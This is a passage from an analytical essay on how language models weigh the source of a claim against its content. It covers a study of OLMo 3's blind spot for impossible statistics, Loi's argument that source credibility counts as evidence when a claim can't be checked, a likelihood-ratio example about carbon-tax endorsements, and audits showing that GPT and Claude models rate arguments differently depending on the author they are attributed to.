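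*Trust, but Don't Verify* followed OLMo 3 through four stages of post-training. The models became better overall at telling a suitable method from an unsuitable one, but remained almost unable to tell valid statistics from impossible ones. The origin of this blind spot is still unclear, because the earliest version tested had already been through some post-training. The paper attributes it to the training text, in which published statistics are nearly always consistent with one another. That is plausible, because checking their consistency would rarely reveal an error and so would do little to improve prediction. There is no similar comparison for sensitivity to motives, since Wu and colleagues didn't test pretrained models separately.

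### When the source ought to matter

All of this assumes some view of how much a source should count. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that ignoring the source is itself a policy, and a bad one whenever the reader can't verify the claim, because who is speaking and what they risk by saying it are then part of the evidence. A common opposing view is that a fair reader judges an argument purely on its merits, so any effect of the author's name is a bias.

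The likelihood ratio used earlier for credit card advice shows why. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an environmental group would endorse a carbon tax with probability 0.95 if the tax would work and 0.90 if it wouldn't. Its endorsement should raise an undecided reader's confidence that the tax would work from 50% to only 51%. Suppose a conservative institute would endorse the tax with probability 0.20 if it would work and 0.04 if it wouldn't. Its endorsement should raise the same reader's confidence from 50% to 83%. A reader who gave both endorsements equal weight would be ignoring useful information.

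Current models respond to the match between author and argument, though not in a way this calculation obviously supports. In a preregistered study that Loi summarizes, GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average rating of 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an antiwar group. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were 0.72 and 0.74, respectively. A simple preference for one organization would have moved the ratings of both arguments in the same direction. Ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also depended on the pairing, while GPT-4o showed very little of this effect.

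If CODEPINK really had made a national-security argument, its departure from its usual position would, if anything, count in the argument's favour. A model might reasonably doubt that CODEPINK wrote it, but that is a doubt about the attribution. Loi objects that the models' written explanations fail to separate three questions: whether the source really said this, how credible the source is, and how good the argument is. In an earlier exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for Germany's limit on public debt lower because it didn't sound like the Social Democrat named as its author. In another conversation, it rated an argument for relaxing the limit higher because the politician named as its author was known for fiscal conservatism. In one conversation it endorsed judging arguments regardless of who makes them, and in another it stressed the importance of the source.

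A source's name should count for more when the reader can't check the claim. The Sokoban player can see whether a move traps a box, and anyone can compute a confidence interval, so a good reputation doesn't justify accepting a bad claim about either. A person reading about an unfamiliar eye disease usually can't examine the patients, and has to consider who is reporting the claim and whether anyone else has reported it. Most of what a chatbot retrieves from the web is also hard to check, so a rule of ignoring sources is a poor way to keep it from trusting the wrong ones.
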